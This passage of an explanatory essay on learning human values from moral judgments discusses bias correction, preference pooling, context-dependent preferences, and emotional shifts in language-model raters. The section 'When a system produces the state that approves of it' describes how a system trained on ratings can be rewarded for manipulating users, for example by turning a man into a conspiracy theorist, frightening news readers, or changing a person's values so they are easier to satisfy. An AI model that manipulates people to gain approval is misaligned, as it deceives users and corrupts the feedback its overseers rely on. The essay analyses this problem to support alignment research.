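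Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation can lead to absurd results. They measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. In one of the simplest pairs, the woman wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, so she never makes a mistake. In a third, she wants the opposite and always chooses the worst way to get it. A sensible account of her biases is longer than any of these, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it occurs.

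One of their appendices contains a close parallel to c. They add a yes-or-no variable to the world that changes nothing except how the person behaves, and then consider four explanations:

- She is rational throughout and her values stay the same. This predicts no change in her behavior, so the data rule it out.
- She is rational throughout and her values change.
- Her values stay the same, but the variable overrides her judgment.
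- The variable overrides her judgment, and by coincidence her values change in exactly the same direction.

The data can't distinguish between the last three. Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider inferring values hopeless, since people do it every day and often agree. They attribute this to shared assumptions about what it is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. The relevance test depends on one such assumption, that a stench is no reason to condemn a theft, and a system can't derive it from ratings alone.

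The theorem therefore matters less for smells, where almost everyone shares the assumption, than for a woman who became patriotic because of a bombing. People disagree about whether her new loyalty is a mistake, so the designers of a value learner can't build in a shared assumption.

### Learning the bias from data

Later researchers have looked for assumptions that are believable but still strong enough to be useful. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents plan, including their biases. They assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar tasks. They also assumed either that the agent plans nearly optimally or that researchers already know what it wants on some of the tasks.

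Learning the bias sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned so imprecisely that its errors outweighed the benefit. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, systems need to combine learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases.

The second version of their approach suggests a way to handle disgust. Researchers could ask people in clean and foul-smelling rooms to judge acts that nobody thinks are more or less wrong because of the smell, measure b on those acts, and use it to correct judgments of other acts. This works only if b is about the same for both sets of acts, and experiments conflict on whether disgust affects judgments of some kinds of acts more than others.

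A system that models people's biases correctly can learn more about what they want than it could if they had no biases. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that the way people depart from rationality carries extra information about their wants. The paper also warns that a system that wrongly assumes people are rational can reach worse conclusions than if it had learned nothing from their behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out mathematically how far people can depart from the standard models of behavior before a system draws faulty conclusions about what they want.

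Another proposal is to record how long people take to choose. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies systems that adapt to new preferences from a few examples, without retraining. It reports that choices between pairs alone are not enough for this, but that adding response times makes it possible to recover the reward parameters. The method also did better when preferences shifted, in experiments on simulated and real human decisions.

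This could help a system notice that someone's judgments have changed and measure by how much, but it doesn't explain a change in the woman's judgment of the treasurer. If she condemns him faster in the foul room, her values may be stronger there, or she may just feel more nauseated.

### Five options and how they fail

Designers have at least five options, each of which depends on an assumption that the ratings can't confirm.

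| Option | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Pool all the answers | Shifts are rare, small or cancel out |
| Model the bias and subtract it | The designers know which shifts are mistakes and how large they are |
| Let values depend on context | A shift shows what matters to people in that context |
| Ask again later | Later judgments made in calm conditions have more authority |
| Ask for reasons as well as choices | People can report what led them to their verdicts |

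Pooling people's answers amounts to applying a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the training data. It proves that standard methods of learning from comparisons, including RLHF, combine hidden contexts by the Borda count, in which an option scores points for every alternative it beats.

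Suppose people compare holding a party indoors, holding it outdoors and canceling it. In 80% of the answers, people are calm and rank the options in that order. In the other 20%, they are frightened and rank them in reverse. If an option gets one point for each alternative it beats, the indoor party averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points per answer, the outdoor party 1 and canceling 0.4, so the system picks the indoor party.

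But suppose calm people value the three options at 2, 1 and 0, and frightened people value them at −10, 1 and 2. The averages are −0.4, 1 and 0.4, so the outdoor party is best. The Borda count doesn't pick it because it ignores how strongly frightened people object to the first option. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether their fear was justified, which is the question that pooling was supposed to avoid.

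The paper proposes estimating a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. The indoor party would then have a very wide range, a sign to designers that something is missing from the data. They would still have to find out whether different people disagreed or the same people judged differently in different moods.

To subtract a bias, designers need a model of it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built such a model for temptation. In it, a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its full value, where k is the discount rate, so a nearby donut can look better than a more valuable meal farther away. They gave the system three episodes in which an agent ate at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. A model that ignores temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts, but theirs gave a probability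 of 0.59 that it preferred the cafe.

People make a similar inference when they explain such behavior. When 120 participants saw an agent that had gone to the cafe before head there again but stop for a donut, they rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. Temptation is a relatively easy case because the agent's route is evidence that it meant to go somewhere else. When a person smells garbage and condemns a thief, there is no similar evidence of how they would otherwise have judged the thief.

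Subtracting too much can also be worse than subtracting nothing. Suppose designers trust the early experiments and use a d of 0.5 when the true effect is 0.11, a mistake they could easily have made by relying on the most famous papers of 2008. Disgusted people condemn the man with the wallet 65% of the time, and the correction lowers this to σ(0.6 − 0.91), or 42%. Calm people condemn him 60% of the time, so the correction increases the error from 5 points to 18 and turns a majority for condemnation into a minority.

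A system that lets values depend on context doesn't have to label anything a bias. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) keeps a person's underlying preference fixed and lets the context change how important each feature of a situation is. For example, someone who wants a robot to stay safe cares more about its distance from the stove when the stove is hot, but her wish for safety hasn't changed. In a study, 12 participants taught the system their own preferences of this kind.

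This works well for an epidemic, because a handshake matters more when it can infect someone. But a system that treated a foul smell as another context would learn to condemn thieves more whenever there was garbage nearby. The designers still have to decide which circumstances belong with the hot stove.

Asking again later has some mathematical support. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if preferences can change, a system that never gets feedback after it acts will make errors in proportion to how long it runs. Suppose there are two actions and the right one switches once, at a random point in 1,000 rounds. Without feedback, the best strategy is to switch halfway through. The real switch is 250 rounds away from the halfway point on average, so the system makes about 250 errors, compared with one if feedback reveals the right action after each round.

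But the proof is about tracking what people want now, not what they would endorse. A system that gets feedback from someone who is still frightened will efficiently learn what she wants while frightened. To apply the endorsement test, designers would have to wait until her fear has passed, and the system would need some basis for acting in the meantime.

Many systems choose follow-up questions by active learning, which saves time by picking the question that should be most informative given the answers so far. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose moral preferences changed partway through. When the change was drastic and the cases had many features, active learning did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because it relied on outdated answers. After a crisis, a system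 should therefore ask at least some questions at random.

Asking for reasons could show how someone reached a verdict. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, and her action fits both motives. But she wants the money if she stayed in because she calculated that her cards were probably better, and she wants to lose if she stayed in because Bob's confidence convinced her he would win.

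A woman who condemns a thief because the stolen wallet held someone's rent money has told us more than one who only answers "wrong". In their later study of kidney choices, Keswani and colleagues explained why designers need this kind of information to choose between two common fixes for unstable answers. Giving more weight to recent answers makes sense if people have legitimately changed their minds, while training methods that tolerate noise make sense if people answer at random.

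When a crisis shifts everyone's moral judgments, giving extra weight to recent answers would increase the crisis's influence, and a method designed for random errors won't correct an error that all the raters share.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to the reasons people give, because what people say about themselves is behavior that a system has to interpret. People can be wrong about why they judged as they did, like the hypnotized participants who invented grounds for suspecting Dan. Designers who ask for reasons assume that an explanation is usually more reliable than a verdict alone. That is plausible when the explanation cites a fact that someone can check, such as the rent money, and less so when the explanation is "he seems like a snob".

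### When a system produces the state that approves of it

A system that talks to people or chooses what they read can itself frighten or disgust them, whereas it had no part in the garbage or the epidemic discussed so far.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this possibility. A person's evaluations depend on a cognitive state, which includes emotions and beliefs as well as preferences, and the system's actions can change that state. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates this at first and rates it −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, though, and from then on he rates each new theory +100. If doing nothing earns zero, the total after n steps is

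−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

This is positive from the third step onward. A system trained to maximize Bob's ratings as he gives them should therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objected when it started.

Fear could play the same role. Suppose a company trains a news app to hide posts that users consider immoral, rewarding it whenever users agree with a decision. After the London bombings, loyalty to Britain rose by about 0.24 standard deviations among people on the left. If frightening headlines increased moral condemnation by as much, agreement with a typical decision to hide a post would rise from 60% to 70%. Over 1,000 hidden posts, the app would gain 100 approvals without making any better decisions. Training would then push the app toward showing frightening headlines, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

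Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's evaluations should count, and find problems with all of them. One rule uses the person's final evaluation. They consider this close to standard RLHF, because raters judge an answer after reading it. This rule gives a system the most freedom to influence people, since their earlier objections don't count. Asking people again later has the same problem. If the app has frightened its users for a year, they may sincerely endorse the values it gave them.

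Using the person's first evaluation avoids rewarding a system for winning her approval later, but it can lock in whatever state she started in. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system started, it would have kept him one. Similarly, a system that learned people's values during an epidemic might go on enforcing those values after the danger had passed.

Another idea is to train a system to consider only its next action. This removes the reward for influencing people gradually, but a shocking headline can still influence them in one step. The strictest rule that Carroll and colleagues propose allows a system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to what would have happened without the system. The two versions of Bob disagree about conspiracy theories, so the rule would permit the system only to do nothing.

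Even near certainty about someone's values may not be enough protection. Suppose a system is 99% sure that a person's calm values are her real ones, and can earn 50 points by serving them. It could instead put her in a state where she wants something very easy to provide. That earns 100 points if the new wants are real and 49.9 if they are not, for an average of

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.9 ≈ 50.4

This is slightly better than 50, so the system should change her. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this danger in general terms, and the numbers here only illustrate it.

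These arguments rest on invented examples and proofs, so they show what training could reward rather than how often it happens. A company could measure its app's effect by withholding the app from a random group and asking everyone the same moral questions. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how people would have changed without the system, and the group without the app provides an estimate of that change. If people who use the app start judging more harshly and the others don't, the company shouldn't treat the users' approval as independent evidence that its decisions are good.

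### Language models as raters

A company could have a language model judge the acts instead of human raters, whose moods may affect their verdicts. The model can't smell garbage in the room, but the wording of a case can still change its verdict.

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added a positive or a negative emotion to each of thousands of everyday moral situations on which people disagree. For example, "buying a purebred puppy" instead of adopting one became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" or "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven language models rated the acceptability of each version from 1 to 7. The table shows the average change in rating for four of them.

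| Model | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |

The small models shifted most. In a separate test of reasonable and unreasonable claims about what someone deserves, adding an emotion sometimes led a model to rate the unreasonable claims higher. This happened in up to 20% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and in 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

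In the fart-spray experiment the judge felt the emotion, but here it belongs to the person being judged and can be relevant. Someone who feels remorse at least recognizes that he may have done wrong, and remorse did make the models more lenient, so a shift in the rating is not always a mistake.

Saim and Jiang also report that people don't shift in the same systematic way. On average, their human raters scored the original situations 3.82 out of 7 for acceptability, the positive versions 4.02 and the negative versions 4.07. But only four people took part, which is too few to establish how humans respond. One of them rated the negative versions 0.85 points higher than the originals, while another rated them 0.26 points lower.

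The narrator's point of view can also change a model's moral judgments. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote dilemmas from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The verdicts of four models were fairly stable when only surface details changed, but very sensitive to changes in point of view. So a company that replaces its human raters with a model has to watch for a new set of irrelevant influences. These are easier to study than the influences on people, because researchers can give a model a hundred versions of the same case without it remembering its earlier answers, as a person would.

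### One foul room or one bad month

How much a circumstance matters for a value learner depends on how far it shifts judgments and how many of them it affects. The table shows how many percentage points off a system would be if it ignored c and the calm rate of condemnation were 60%.

| Share of answers affected | d = 0.11 | d = 0.24 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
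| 100% | 4.7 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

If one rater in a hundred works in a foul-smelling room, the error is about a twentieth of a point. Even if disgust had as large an effect as the early experiments found, the error would be only a fifth of a point. If a company collects all its judgments in the month after an attack, and the attack shifts them by 0.24, the error is ten points, and hiring more raters doesn't reduce it.

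Designers should therefore worry much more about when they collect judgments than about the air in a rater's office. Spreading collection over a year would reduce the ten-point error to less than one point if only one of the twelve months was affected. But the pandemic studies found little general increase in the strictness of moral judgments, so a crisis won't necessarily cause an error this large.

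The most basic check is to record the date and place of every judgment, along with major local events. This takes almost no effort, and without it nobody can estimate b afterwards. Designers should also mix different kinds of acts at random across dates, so that a bad month can't affect only the questions about disloyalty.

They could also ask people to compare acts instead of rating them one at a time. If a smell makes both acts seem worse by b, the difference between them stays the same:

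(w·x₁ + b) − (w·x₂ + b) = w·(x₁ − x₂)

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses a similar idea to train systems on people's live ratings. Because raters' standards drift over time, it compares ratings only within windows of about five seconds and treats differences smaller than 5% of the scale as ties. But comparisons can show only that betraying a friend is worse than keeping a wallet, not whether either act is bad enough to punish. They also don't remove the shift if danger makes people give more weight to loyalty in particular, because people then judge only the betrayal more harshly.

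Repeating some questions every month would reveal such changes. If different people answer each time, about 350 answers a month would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%, while a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,500. Fewer would be needed if the same people answered every month.

Comparing regions helps separate the effect of a local crisis from the effects of everything else that happened that month. Suppose the share of people who condemn betraying a friend rises from 60% to 70% in a city after an attack, and from 60% to 63% in a distant region. If the two places would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the attack raised the city's share by seven percentage points. If the attack also frightened people in the distant region and raised condemnation there, its effect in the city was larger than seven points.

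When a check finds a shift, the designers shouldn't just delete the affected answers. Judgments about crowded parties made during an epidemic may be the best available guide to what people want during the next one. A system could keep them for that purpose, labeled with the infection rate at the time. For theft and disloyalty, it could rely on answers collected outside the epidemic.
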